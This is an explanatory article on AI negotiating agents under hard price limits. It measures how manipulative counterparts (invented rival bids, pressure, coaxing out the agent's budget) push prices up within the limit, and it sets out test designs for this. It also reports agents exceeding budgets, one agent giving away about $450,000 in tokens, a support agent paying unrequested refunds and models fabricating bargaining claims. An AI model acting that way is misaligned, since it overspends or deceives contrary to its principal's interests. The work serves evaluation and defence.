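# Bad deals that stay within an AI negotiator's hard price limit

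## What a price limit checks and what makes a deal bad

An AI negotiator is a software agent that bargains over a price for a person or firm, its principal. It usually runs on a large language model, which reads the other side's messages, writes the replies and chooses what to offer and accept. Language models do not always follow instructions, so a builder who gives such an agent real money may add a hard limit in code outside the model. The limit is the highest price a buying agent can commit to, or the lowest price a selling agent can commit to. The code blocks any price beyond the limit but not a poor price within it, so a buying agent can overpay on every purchase without a single violation in its log.

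### How the check works

The model produces an action, such as an offer of $85 or an acceptance at $99. A short piece of ordinary code reads the price p and compares it with a stored limit L. For a buying agent, the code allows the action if p ≤ L. Otherwise it blocks the action and returns an error, and the model can try a lower price or walk away. The code has to check offers as well as acceptances, because the other side can accept an offer as soon as it arrives.

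The code must also identify which price is binding. In free conversation, a price may be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, solved this in their bargaining simulator by giving the model separate tool calls for making an offer, accepting or rejecting one, and sending a message. Only the first two can commit anyone to a price, so checking those is enough. Messages remain unrestricted, so the model can still reveal its limit in them.

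Payment systems have begun to include the same kind of check. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open protocol for purchases that an AI agent makes for a user, sometimes while the user is away. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, assumes that the shopping agent uses a language model and requires deterministic code for every validation step. For an unattended purchase, the user approves constraints in advance and the agent fills in the payment. The provider of the payment credential then checks the payment against the constraints and returns an error if any constraint fails. The price test in AP2's *Payment Mandate* consists of a maximum, an optional minimum and a currency. In the sample data, the maximum is $200.00 and the payment is $199.00, which passes. Other constraints cover the payee, the payment instrument, the date, how often the agent may buy and how much it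 may spend in total over repeated purchases. None of the constraints compares the price with any other price, so the $199.00 payment would pass whether it was a bargain or double the going rate.

A limit stated only in the model's instructions is weaker than one enforced in code. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real consumer products with the budget stated in the prompt. Some buyers paid more than their budget, and some sellers accepted less than wholesale cost. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had to repeat to their agents that the minimum acceptable price was absolute, because agents in earlier trials had compromised on it or treated it as a target. Such violations are rarer in later results. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models, and each model broke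 its own limit in under 1% of the cases where a mutually beneficial deal existed. Where none existed, the highest rate was 2.3%, for GPT-4.1 as a seller. Enforcing the limit in code is worth doing because it prevents the remaining violations, but for models like these there are fairly few to prevent.

### The bargaining terms, on a $100 item

Whether a price is bad depends on quantities that the check does not use. A party's reservation price is the price at which it is indifferent between the deal and no deal. Write b for the buyer's reservation price, which is what the item is worth to the buyer, and s for the seller's, which in the simplest case is the seller's cost. If b is at least s, every price from s to b leaves both sides no worse off than walking away, and that range is the zone of possible agreement. Its width, b − s, is the surplus, the value that the trade creates and the price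 divides. At a price p the buyer keeps b − p and the seller keeps p − s. The surplus shares are therefore:

- buyer's share = (b − p)/(b − s)
- seller's share = (p − s)/(b − s)

The two add up to one. If s is above b, no price suits both sides, and the right outcome is no deal.

Suppose an item is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller $60, and the buyer's agent has a hard limit of $100. The zone of possible agreement runs from $60 to $100, and the surplus is $40. Suppose also that the agent would settle at $80 with a seller who bargains honestly.

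| Price | Limit check | Buyer keeps | Buyer's share | Paid above $80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | passes | $20 | 50% | $0 |
| $81 | passes | $19 | 47.5% | $1 |
| $99 | passes | $1 | 2.5% | $19 |
| $100 | passes | $0 | 0% | $20 |
| $101 | blocked | no deal | none | none |

The deals at $81 and $99 both pass, so an audit that counts violations would score them equally, even though the buyer keeps $19 from the first and $1 from the second.

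The $80 in this example is the reference price, which is the price the same agent would have reached against a counterpart that does not manipulate it. The within-limit loss is the amount paid above the reference price on a deal that respects the limit, so it is $1 at $81 and $19 at $99. The slack is the difference between the reference price and the limit, here $20. The within-limit loss on a single deal cannot exceed the slack, so the slack determines how much loss a limit can prevent.

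Here the reference price happens to be the midpoint between cost and value, which Deng and colleagues call the fair price. Their agents, both running on Gemini 1.0 Ultra and neither knowing the other's valuation, settled about 8.7% of the surplus away from it, or roughly $3.50 on a surplus of $40. Other agents will have other reference prices. A weak bargainer, for example, might reach only $92 against the same honest seller. The choice of seller also matters. When Zhu and colleagues kept GPT-3.5 as the seller and changed the buyer model, the gap between the largest and smallest average discount was 2.6%. When they kept GPT-3.5 as the buyer and changed the seller model, the gap was 14.9%. Anyone who measures a reference price should therefore use the same baseline seller throughout and name it. Bergemann and colleagues use the term "reference price" differently, for the midpoint of an item's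 historical price range.

Researchers who train or score negotiating agents distinguish compliance from deal quality. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a buyer model with its share of the surplus. An offer above the budget earned −1, and a deal at exactly the budget earned 0, the same as walking away. By that formula, the $99 deal above earns 0.025 and the $81 deal earns 0.475, whereas a pass-or-fail check would score them the same. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 language-model agents a reservation price as a hard constraint and measured violations and captured surplus separately. The strongest models closed nearly every feasible deal but differed in how much of the surplus they kept.

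### Where the limit comes from

The builder sets the hard limit in software, whereas the reservation price depends on the principal. Both are $100 in the example because the builder based the limit on what the item is worth. Builders also base limits on the money available or on a market quote. The table applies each method to the same item, assuming an account balance of $150 and a rival shop's quote of $85.

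| Source of the limit | Limit | Slack above $80 | Buyer's result at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the item is worth | $100 | $20 | $0 |
| Money available | $150 | $70 | −$50 |
| Market quote | $85 | $5 | $15 |

If the price limit equals the item's worth, no deal within it can leave the principal worse off than not buying. But the gap between the reference price and the limit equals the whole gain the principal would have made at the reference price, so the seller can take all of that gain without exceeding the limit.

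A limit based on the money available doesn't provide even this guarantee. Zhu and colleagues say the buyer's budget represents "account balances or spending caps". They tested five budget levels, which would be $120, $100, $80, $60 and $48 for an item with a retail price of $100 and a wholesale price of $60. The highest budget is above the retail price, and some buyer agents did offer more than retail. If the limit were an account balance of $150, code would allow the buyer to pay $130 for an item worth $100 to them.

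This source leaves the most slack for a principal who can comfortably afford the item, because a bank balance, unlike a valuation or a quote, carries no information about the item. It depends on income, savings and other uses of the money. A single spending cap must also be high enough for the largest purchase the agent may make, so it hardly constrains the small ones. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which Claude models traded second-hand goods for 69 of the company's employees, gave each agent $100 to spend. The median item sold for $12. If that median serves as a rough reference price, a $100 cap on the typical item would have left about $88 of slack. The ranking reverses for a buyer who is short of cash. A balance of $70 would block the $80 deal and its $20 gain.

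An independent seller's quote for the same item tends to be closest to the reference price, so using it as the limit leaves the least slack. But quotes go out of date, and a limit set from a quote below the seller's cost of $60 would prevent any deal. A list price supplied by the counterpart is hardly independent evidence. If a quote exceeds what the item is worth to the buyer, that value should be the limit instead.

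Users rarely explain which kind of number they have in mind. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives two typical instructions, one to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100 and the other to buy two concert tickets without spending more than $1000. The shoe figure looks like it was taken from a market price, and the ticket figure looks like a spending cap. Once stored as a maximum, each is only a number with a currency, with no record of how much slack it includes. A builder who wants to know has to ask the user when the user sets the limit.

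### The same problem for a selling agent

For an agent that sells, the limit is a floor, so a price passes if p ≥ L. With a floor of $60 in the running example, a sale at $61 passes even though the seller keeps only $1 of the $40 surplus. The slack is the reference price of $80 minus the floor, again $20, and the within-limit loss is how far the sale price falls below $80.

Liu and colleagues built such a floor into their training environment. The software intercepted any response from the seller model that was below its cost, so every completed sale was at or above cost. Sellers still got worse deals as training went on, because the buyer model learned to open low and argue persuasively, and it ended up extracting more surplus than much larger models did.

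A price floor also doesn't show whether the selling agent negotiated badly. In Anthropic's marketplace, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 handled the sale and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Any floor of $38 or less would have allowed both sales.

### Manipulation and weak bargaining

Suppose a buyer's agent with a $100 limit pays $95 for an item. The agent may have bargained weakly, giving way too fast to a seller who asked $110, came down slowly and told no lies. Or the seller may have manipulated the agent into raising its offer by inventing a rival bid of $94 and a deadline one minute away. Manipulation here means moving the agent's price by false claims, or by pressure or planted instructions that carry no true information about the deal. In both cases the code compares $95 with $100 and allows the payment.

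A model can bargain badly even when the other side does nothing to cause it. Before training, the buyer model of Liu and colleagues tended to open with an offer very close to its budget, which left it almost no room to bargain. Instructions can also encourage weak bargaining. The prompt for the car-trading agents in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) includes the line "Any deal above your reservation value is better than no deal". This is correct economics, but a model that uses it as its rule for accepting offers and has no target price has no reason to refuse $99. Anthropic did not make its marketplace especially adversarial, but estimated that a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less for the same item than a buyer with Haiku. The people involved could not tell the difference, rating Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05 on a seven-point scale where the middle meant fair to both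 sides.

A counterpart that is itself a language model can manipulate the negotiator. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models, most of all GPT-o4-mini, fabricated claims about their best alternative to a deal. A high opening price is harder to classify, because sellers are free to ask for one and it isn't a lie, but it can raise the final price. An evaluator has to decide beforehand whether the honest baseline seller opens high, since the reference price depends on that decision.

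The definitions separate manipulation from weak bargaining as causes of a bad deal. Suppose a lying seller gets the weak agent, whose reference price is $92, to pay $95. The within-limit loss is the $3 due to manipulation. It excludes the further $12 the agent gives up through weak bargaining, compared with an agent that would have reached $80. The buyer's surplus share, which is 12.5% at $95, reflects both amounts. A test that reports only the within-limit loss would therefore make a consistently poor negotiator look almost safe.

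Zhang and colleagues offer one way to test for both. Their simulated counterparts follow fixed rules that the evaluator knows, so the evaluator can compute a near-ideal strategy and measure how far an agent falls short of it. One of the six families of counterpart is adversarial. Worse results against that family indicate sensitivity to pressure, but only imperfectly, because it also bargains harder on price. To isolate the effect of manipulation, a tester would need two sellers with identical pricing rules and different messages.

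## How to calculate the share of losses a limit prevents

A hard limit prevents part of the loss on a manipulated deal and lets the rest through. How much the limit prevents depends on the limit itself, L, the reference price r that the agent would pay an honest seller, and the price q that the agent would pay a manipulating seller if there were no limit.

### The split on a single deal

Without a limit, manipulation costs the buyer q − r. With a limit, the result depends on whether q is above L. If it isn't, the code never intervenes and the buyer loses the full q − r. If it is, the code blocks the deal. Suppose for now that the two sides then settle at exactly L, the highest price the code allows. The buyer loses L − r, which is the slack, and the limit saves q − L. In both cases:

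- loss prevented = max(0, q − L)
- loss let through = min(q, L) − r

The two amounts add up to q − r. The formulas assume that r ≤ L and r ≤ q. For a selling agent, the signs flip, so the limit prevents a loss of max(0, L − q) and lets through a loss of r − max(q, L).

The item from the earlier example has a reference price of $80 and a limit of $100. Three manipulating sellers would get $90, $98 and $130 for it if the agent had no limit.

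| Price without a limit | Total loss | Prevented | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| $98 | $18 | $0 | $18 |
| $130 | $50 | $30 | $20 |
| Total | $78 | $30 | $48 |

The limit prevents $30 of the $78 in losses, or 38%. Adding up the dollars before dividing matters because averaging the percentages for the three deals (0%, 0% and 60%) counts the $10 loss as much as the $50 loss and gives only 20%. A violation report would show that the limit stopped 100% of violations, because one of the three prices broke the limit and the code blocked it.

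A lower limit prevents more of the loss. If the builder sets the limit at the rival shop's quote of $85, all three prices are above it. The limit then prevents losses of $5, $13 and $45, a total of $63 or 81%, and still allows a loss of $5 per deal. This calculation assumes that every blocked deal still goes through at $85.

### When blocked deals collapse

After the limit blocks a deal, the seller may refuse any lower price the model offers. If the deal collapses, the buyer pays nothing and gets nothing. Compared with an honest deal at the reference price, the buyer loses a surplus of b − r, which here is $100 − $80 = $20.

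With the $85 limit, three collapses cost the buyer $60. Manipulation without a limit would have cost $78, so the limit now prevents only $18, or 23%. The collapse of the $130 deal saves the buyer $30, but the collapses of the $90 and $98 deals cost $10 and $2, because an item worth $100 was still worth buying at those prices. In general, a collapse helps the buyer if q is above the item's value and hurts if q is below it.

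The $100 limit prevents 38% of the loss whether or not the blocked deal collapses, because the limit equals the item's value. The code blocks only the $130 deal. If that deal then settles at $100, the buyer pays what the item is worth and gains nothing, just as if the deal had collapsed.

Whether the $85 limit is better than the $100 limit therefore depends on how often blocked deals collapse. Each collapse costs $15 more than a settlement at $85. If a fraction c of blocked deals collapse, the $85 limit prevents $63 − $45c in losses on average. This is more than the $30 the $100 limit prevents as long as c is below about 73%.

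The collapse rate depends partly on what the software does after a block. *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model seller with a price floor of $90 against 50 adversarial buyer profiles. Without any controls, every negotiation ended in a deal. With two versions that blocked forbidden actions without replacing them, 60% and 62% of negotiations ended in a deal, and the average negotiation grew from about three rounds to more than eight. With a version that raised any price below $90 to $90, 94% did. The controls also covered other behavior, such as giving out the seller's bank details, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often a price limit alone would make deals collapse. If 40% of blocked deals collapsed in the running example, the $85 limit would prevent $45 of the $78, or 58%.

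Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how often agents recover after being blocked in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, though for a rule about the order of steps rather than a price. Their software blocked refunds when a support agent had skipped a required step. In one configuration, 6 of the 8 blocked runs later completed a valid refund, and in another, 8 of 12 did.

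Replacing a forbidden price with the limit lets more deals close, but the extra deals may be worth little. Shi and colleagues treat $90 as the seller's reservation price, so any sale at exactly $90 brought the seller no surplus. They also note that a buyer who works out the replacement rule could keep every offer at the floor, though they did not test this.

### Rare large overruns

The example has one overrun in three deals. In practice, overruns may be much rarer and much larger, in which case the share prevented depends mostly on their size.

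Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases with $5 of slack on each, and manipulation takes all of the slack every time. The limit lets through $5,000 in losses. Suppose also that five of the purchases would each have gone $400 above the limit. The limit prevents $2,000 of a total loss of $7,000, or 29%. If those five purchases would each have gone $4,000 above it, the limit prevents $20,000 of $25,000, or 80%. A log that only counts violations would record five blocked and none executed in both cases.

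More generally, let f be the fraction of deals that would break the limit, x the average amount by which they would exceed it, and w the average loss inside the limit over all deals. Then:

- share prevented = f·x / (w + f·x)

With f = 0.005 and w = $5, the limit prevents half of the loss when the average overrun is $1,000.

The fraction f depends on the agent as well as the sellers. When Liu and colleagues tested their buyer model against a begging seller, its budget violation rate was 7.81% before training and 0.20% after. At those rates, with the $5 and $400 from the example, the limit would prevent 86% of the loss before training and 14% after. The limit is equally strict in both cases, but it prevents a smaller share after training because the agent violates its budget less often. A low share is therefore not a reason to remove the limit.

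A single extreme error can outweigh many small losses. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent a stranger its entire holding of about 52 million crypto tokens. Its operator valued them at about $450,000. The stranger had asked for about $320. The transfer was reportedly an error, not a negotiated price, but a cap of a few hundred dollars would have prevented nearly all of the loss. About 90,000 purchases that each lost $5 would add up to the same amount.

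Repeated small losses cause the opposite problem, because each one passes the check on a single deal. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) simulated an attack on crypto trades in which every trade stayed within the per-trade rule. A budget for the whole session reduced the attacker's gain but did not eliminate it. *APEX* (2026) gives a formal guarantee that if software checks every payment before it settles, the money lost in one budget period cannot exceed the budget. But a budget for 1,000 honest purchases at $95 each has to be at least $95,000, far more than the $5,000 at stake within the price limit.

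Counting bad deals can rank two agents differently from adding up the dollars they lost. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) had 12 models buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. In one task, a seller asked for a second payment for a filing that the buyer already had. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the extra $0.001 and failed the task. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the filing from another seller for $0.010, and passed. Both stayed within the $0.024 budget, and the run that failed cost $0.009 less in total. The failure doesn't measure money lost, but it is still worth recording because an agent that pays a false charge of a tenth of a cent might pay a larger one.

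Rare overruns also make small tests unreliable. If 0.5% of purchases would break the limit, a test with 100 purchases has a 61% chance of containing no overruns, and the tester would conclude that the limit prevents nothing. If the test contained exactly one overrun, of $400, the estimate would be 44%. The true share is 29%, which a test of this size cannot produce. A more reliable method is to use the test only to estimate the average loss inside the limit, which occurs on ordinary deals, and then calculate the share prevented for several assumed rates and sizes of overrun.

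### How the reference price changes the result

The amount prevented, q − L, does not depend on the reference price, r. When a blocked deal collapses, the buyer loses b − r instead of q − r, so the limit prevents q − b, which does not depend on r either. The choice of reference price therefore changes only the loss the limit lets through and, as a result, the percentage of losses it prevents. The table applies four possible reference prices to the same three deals with the $100 limit.

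| Reference price | Total loss | Prevented | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's cost, $60 | $138 | $30 | 22% |
| A near-ideal bargainer's price, assumed to be $70 | $108 | $30 | 28% |
| The same agent's price with an honest seller, $80 | $78 | $30 | 38% |
| A rival shop's quote, $85 | $63 | $30 | 48% |

A tester can make the limit look effective by choosing a high reference price. The tester should therefore choose the reference price before seeing the results, and should report the losses prevented and let through in dollars as well as the percentage prevented.

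The right baseline for measuring losses from manipulation alone is the price the same agent gets from an honest seller. Using a near-ideal bargainer's price instead also counts losses from weak bargaining. Zhang and colleagues find the near-ideal strategy in their simulator by working backward from the last round and choosing the actions with the highest expected surplus. The best of their 13 agents earned about 77% as much as that strategy. They also ran simple agents that move 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their reservation price with every offer. These agents are easier to build and provide a less demanding baseline.

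Measuring losses against the list price requires no test runs. Chen and colleagues count any payment above the list price as an error. This works for data sold at fixed prices, but less well where sellers expect to bargain. If an honest seller would come down from a list price of $85 to $80, a manipulating seller can hold the agent at $85, and the $5 loss won't appear in the results.

The honest seller's opening price can also change the percentage. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* found that final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. If an honest seller opens high and this raises the reference price, the manipulating seller appears to do less harm. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 39.9% to 52.7% when the retail price of the goods went from 60 to 120. Testers should therefore measure the reference price separately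 for each item, because the split on cheap items may not hold for expensive ones.

### A trial with four cells

The formulas assume that the limit changes only the prices above it, which may be wrong. A model that receives an error at $130 may tell the seller that it can't go above $100, and the seller may then hold out for $100. If all three sellers in the example learned the limit and got $100, the buyer would lose $60 instead of $48, and the limit would prevent 23% of the losses instead of 38%.

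A tester can run the same agent against a neutral seller and a manipulating seller, with and without the limit enforced, using the same items and random seeds in all four conditions. The conditions without enforcement need simulated money because the agent may overspend badly.

The result should be the buyer's surplus and not the price, because a collapsed deal has no price. The surplus is b − p for a deal and zero for no deal. It has to be negative when the buyer pays more than the item is worth. The formal definition in Bergemann and colleagues sets utility to minus infinity in that case, which suits a test of rule-following but makes it impossible to average dollars. For the three deals with the $85 limit, if all blocked deals collapse, the total surplus in each cell would be:

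| | Limit not enforced | Limit enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral seller | $60 | $60 |
| Manipulating seller | −$18 | $0 |

The manipulation costs $60 − (−$18) = $78 without the limit. Enforcing the limit recovers $0 − (−$18) = $18 of that, or 23%, as before. This calculation uses only three of the four cells. The fourth, the neutral seller with the limit enforced, shows whether the limit also harms honest trade. In the example it doesn't, because every honest deal is at $80, but real honest prices vary. If they were $70, $80 and $90, the $85 limit would block the $90 deal, and if the negotiation then collapsed, the buyer would lose $10 without any manipulation.

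The hard part is making the cells differ only in the ways the tester intends. Stettler and colleagues ran a test in which a customer asked a support agent for a $1,200 refund, which the agent should have passed on to someone with more authority. With no limit in the software, the agent paid a refund in 54 of 60 runs. With a $500 limit, no refund exceeded $500, but in nine runs the agent paid $500 that the customer had not agreed to accept instead. The code blocked an attempt above $500 only once. The second setup also gave the agent different instructions and a different way of calling its tools, which probably explains most of the drop, so comparing the two setups would overstate how many refunds the limit prevented.

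Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, found the same kind of error in their own work. They tested two marketplace rules in simulated hotel bookings with language models of three sizes. The rules seemed to raise the combined gain of buyer and seller by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units, but the agents under the rules also used a different offer format and procedure for choosing an offer. Once every agent used the same format and procedure, the changes were +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8. In a price-limit trial, only the code that blocks a price should therefore differ between the four cells. All four should use the same tools, offer format and prompt, including whether the prompt states the limit.

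The neutral seller used for comparison should also write about as much as the manipulative one, but without lies or pressure, because extra text alone may change the negotiator's results. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable experiment on coding agents with limits on the amount of text they could process and generate. The experiment separately varied whether software enforced the budget and whether the prompt mentioned it. Enforcing a medium budget lowered the share of solved tasks from 73.5% to 53.5%. Under the enforced budget, adding an unrelated sentence of similar length to the prompt raised success by 7.2 percentage points, and telling the agent its budget did no better than that sentence.

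The tester also has to check that manipulation gets the seller a better deal. When Zhu and Chang told a seller model to press harder for profit, it earned 33.8 units per negotiation, compared with 57.5 under the standard prompt, although they tried this on only three buyer profiles. Zhang and colleagues avoid relying on such prompts by having code choose the counterpart's prices and a separate language model only put each decision into words, so the honest and dishonest sellers can share one pricing rule. If the dishonest seller gets no more than the honest one when the limit is off, the limit has no loss to prevent and the percentage is meaningless.

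Each item also needs several runs in every cell. In Zhu and Chang's single runs, the four buyer profiles that gained most from the marketplace rules gained an average of 229 units. In three new runs per profile and condition, their average gain was 37.6 units, with a 95% interval from −34.2 to 109.3. A tester should average the repeated runs for each item before comparing items, because ten runs on one item don't count as ten independent items. Fixing the random seeds helps, but Nabi and colleagues did this and still could not reproduce the model's output exactly.

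### What published experiments cover

No research preprint seems to report all four cells. Companies may have run such trials without publishing them.

Shi and colleagues come closest to measuring this share. They ran each hostile buyer profile with and without enforcement of the seller's $90 floor, using the same seeds, but had no neutral buyers, so their experiment provides no reference price. It also doesn't show how many dollars the floor saved, because their measure of the seller's reward counts the profit margin on any sale below the floor as zero. Sales at $85 and $40 therefore score the same, apart from a small penalty for each round. On that measure, enforcement can seem to cost money. With enforcement, the average reward fell from 26.95 to 18.39 when the seller ran on GPT-5.4, but rose from 19.72 to 21.67 with Qwen-3.5.

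Other experiments vary either the counterpart or the checks. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, compared negotiations with and without software that checks each message against the bargaining rules, with 30 runs per condition, but none of their counterparts tried to manipulate. Zhang and colleagues tested the same agents against candid and adversarial counterparts, but counted limit violations without comparing enforced and unenforced limits. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) includes cooperative and adversarial counterparts and compares prices set by code with prices set freely by a language model. Because the code replaces the model's whole pricing strategy, the comparison can't isolate the effect of a limit.

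Shi and colleagues' setup would need the fewest changes. A tester would need to add neutral buyers with the same seeds and record the final price of every sale, including sales below the floor.

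## How to test whether a higher limit raises the price paid

An agent with a higher limit may bargain less hard and pay an honest seller more for the same item. Limit pass-through measures this effect as the change in the average price paid when the limit rises by one dollar and nothing else changes. The four-cell trial doesn't show this effect because it switches the limit on and off, whereas here the limit stays on and the builder changes the amount.

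### The test and its slope

The tester runs the same agent on the same item against the same honest seller at several limits, and code enforces each limit. If the agent's prompt normally states the limit, that number changes too, but every other word of the prompt stays the same. Suppose the item is worth $100 to the buyer throughout, and four limits give these results:

| Limit | Average price | Distance to the limit | Buyer keeps |
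|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $82 | $8 | $18 |
| $100 | $85 | $15 | $15 |
| $120 | $91 | $29 | $9 |
| $150 | $100 | $50 | $0 |

The pass-through between two limits is the difference in average price divided by the difference in limit. Here it is 0.30 at every step, so the buyer pays 30 cents more on average for each dollar added to the limit. Every deal passes the limit check, and the gap between the average price and the limit widens as the limit rises. At a limit of $150, the buyer gains nothing on average, although the seller never lied.

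The within-limit loss also leaves out this cost, because here the reference price rises with the limit. A tester who measured the reference price only at the $150 limit would get $100 and report no loss. The tester can see the cost only by comparing reference prices across limits. Raising the limit from $90 to $150 adds $18 to each purchase, or $18,000 over 1,000 purchases.

With more than two limits, the tester can fit a straight line to the prices and report its slope. The slope's precision depends on how much prices vary between runs. If their standard deviation is $10 at each limit, 20 negotiations at each of the four limits give a 95% margin of error of about ±0.10. Five negotiations at each limit give about ±0.19, which is too wide to distinguish a pass-through of 0.30 from one of 0.15.

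A single slope can also hide where the limit affects the price. Suppose another agent accepts the first price within its limit, and the seller opens at a list price of $110 and comes down by $5 a round. The agent pays $90 at the $90 limit, $100 at the $100 limit, and $110 at the $120 and $150 limits. A line through these prices has a slope of 0.31, almost the same as before. But for this agent, each extra dollar of limit raises the price by a dollar only up to the list price, so a limit of $150 does no more harm than one of $120. The tester should therefore report the pass-through for each step as well as the overall slope.

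If raising the limit further above the seller's opening price still raises the price paid, early acceptance doesn't explain the increase. Either the buyer offers more when its limit is higher, or the seller has found out the limit.

### Keeping everything else the same

The item's worth to the buyer must stay fixed while the limit changes. A buyer who values an item more loses more if the negotiation fails, so its agent can reasonably concede sooner. If the two sides split the surplus evenly and the seller's cost is $60, the price is $80 when the item is worth $100 and $90 when it is worth $120. The price rises by half the increase in worth, a pass-through of 0.50, even though the agent has not bargained badly.

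In Zhang and colleagues' simulator, the buyer prompt gives the model a single reservation price and defines its payoff as that number minus the price paid. A tester who adapted the simulator by raising this number would be telling the model both that it may spend more and that the item is worth more. To separate the two effects, the prompt would need to state both a value and a limit. Many deployed agents receive only a limit, and a model may well treat it as the item's value.

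Small differences in the prompt can also change the result. Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, gave buyer agents an emotion and a one-line instruction on how to behave. Across five models, buyers told to act happy closed 28.9% of negotiations at an average discount of 10.1%, while buyers told to act fearful closed 3.5% at an average discount of 17.4%. A tester who changed the prompt's tone while raising the limit could easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

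The type of seller determines which causes of pass-through the test can detect. If code sets the seller's prices and ignores the buyer's messages, the limit can affect the price only through the buyer's own offers and acceptances. A language-model seller can also use what the buyer says. If both sellers start from the same opening price, and the price paid rises more steeply with the limit when the seller is a language model, that suggests the buyer is leaking its limit. One version of the language-model seller should ask for the buyer's budget in its first message, because real sellers do.

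A language model that hasn't been trained to bargain may also be too weak a seller for this test. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller to negotiate with several buyers at once, each with a hidden budget. The seller had too few messages to bargain fully with everyone, so it learned to probe for the buyers with the most to spend and concentrate on them. It extracted substantially more surplus than frontier models did. With a seller like this, a higher limit may raise the price even if the buyer never states the limit.

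### What Zhu and colleagues found

Zhu and colleagues ran the closest published version of this test. Their nine models were o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself. Each pairing negotiated over 50 products sampled from a set of cars, electronics and real estate, once at each of five budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations if every trial was completed. A negotiation could last up to 30 rounds, and a separate model, GPT-4o, extracted the prices and judged whether the buyer had accepted.

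Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The budgets ranged from 0.8 times the wholesale cost to 1.2 times the retail price:

| Budget | Definition | On an item with retail price $100 and wholesale cost $60 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 × retail | $120 |
| Retail | retail | $100 |
| Mid | halfway between retail and wholesale | $80 |
| Wholesale | wholesale | $60 |
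| Low | 0.8 × wholesale | $48 |

The buyer was prompted to get the lowest possible price within its budget, but the average discount from the retail price still shrank by nearly nine percentage points between the smallest and largest budgets. On the $100 item, this would raise the price by almost $9 over a $72 range of budgets, or about 12 cents per extra dollar of budget. The researchers attribute this to early settlement, in which buyers tended to accept an offer as soon as it fell below the budget instead of pressing for a better one, especially when the budget was at or above the retail price.

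The same experiment shows why a count of violations would miss this. The share of negotiations that ended in an over-budget deal ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for the smaller Qwen2.5 model, with GPT-3.5 at 6.25% and o3 at 2.73%. No model exceeded the retail or high budget, so all of these deals occurred at the three lower budgets. If the overall rates weight the five budgets equally, the range over the three lower budgets is 0.6% to 19.6%.

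Some buyers stayed within the high budget but still paid more than the retail price, which both sides knew. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen2.5 models did this at least occasionally, while the other five did not. GPT-4o-mini overpaid in this way even though it had the lowest over-budget rate of the nine models. A hard limit at the retail price would have blocked all of these purchases, which a limit at the high budget would have allowed.

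When the researchers read a sample of the conversations, they found that overpayment often began when the seller asked for the buyer's budget early on and the buyer disclosed it. The seller then based its offers on that budget, even when it was above the list price, and the buyer accepted without objecting. For example, if the buyer had a $120 budget for a $100 item, the seller might ask $118, which the buyer would see as within its budget. A higher limit can therefore raise the price paid above the seller's original asking price.

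The researchers read only a sample, so their account doesn't show how often disclosure caused overpayment. It is also unclear how firmly the prompt discouraged disclosure. The paper says the prompt told buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but the full buyer prompt in its appendix doesn't contain that line.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a case from the study that a hard limit would have stopped. A buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically cost $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900. The agent did fairly well by discount alone, getting 10% off, but it went $400 over the buyer's budget.

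### How much of the nine-point gap is selection

A lower limit can raise the average discount on completed deals without changing how anyone bargains, because it removes the expensive deals. Suppose an agent's prices for a $100 item are $70, $80 and $90, equally often, whatever its limit. With a limit of $100, all three deals close and the average discount is 20%. With a limit of $75, only the $70 deal closes and the average discount is 30%. The apparent pass-through is 0.40, higher than in the first example, although the true pass-through is zero.

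The same thing happens by construction with the budgets Zhu and colleagues chose. The table shows the smallest discount that a deal within budget can have. The second item is a Toyota Camry from their dataset, with a retail price of $26,995 and a wholesale cost of $21,596.

| Budget | $100 item, wholesale cost $60 | Toyota Camry |
|---|---|---|
| High | −20% | −20% |
| Retail | 0% | 0% |
| Mid | 20% | 10% |
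| Wholesale | 40% | 20% |
| Low | 52% | 36% |

At the wholesale budget, only a price equal to the wholesale cost satisfies both sides' constraints. No price satisfies both at the low budget, so every deal there breaks at least one constraint.

Whether this affects the nine-point gap depends on which negotiations went into the average, and that is unclear from the paper's formula for the discount. The formula is the retail price minus the last price proposed in the negotiation, divided by the retail price. The formulas for the seller's profit are explicitly limited to successful deals, but the discount formula isn't.

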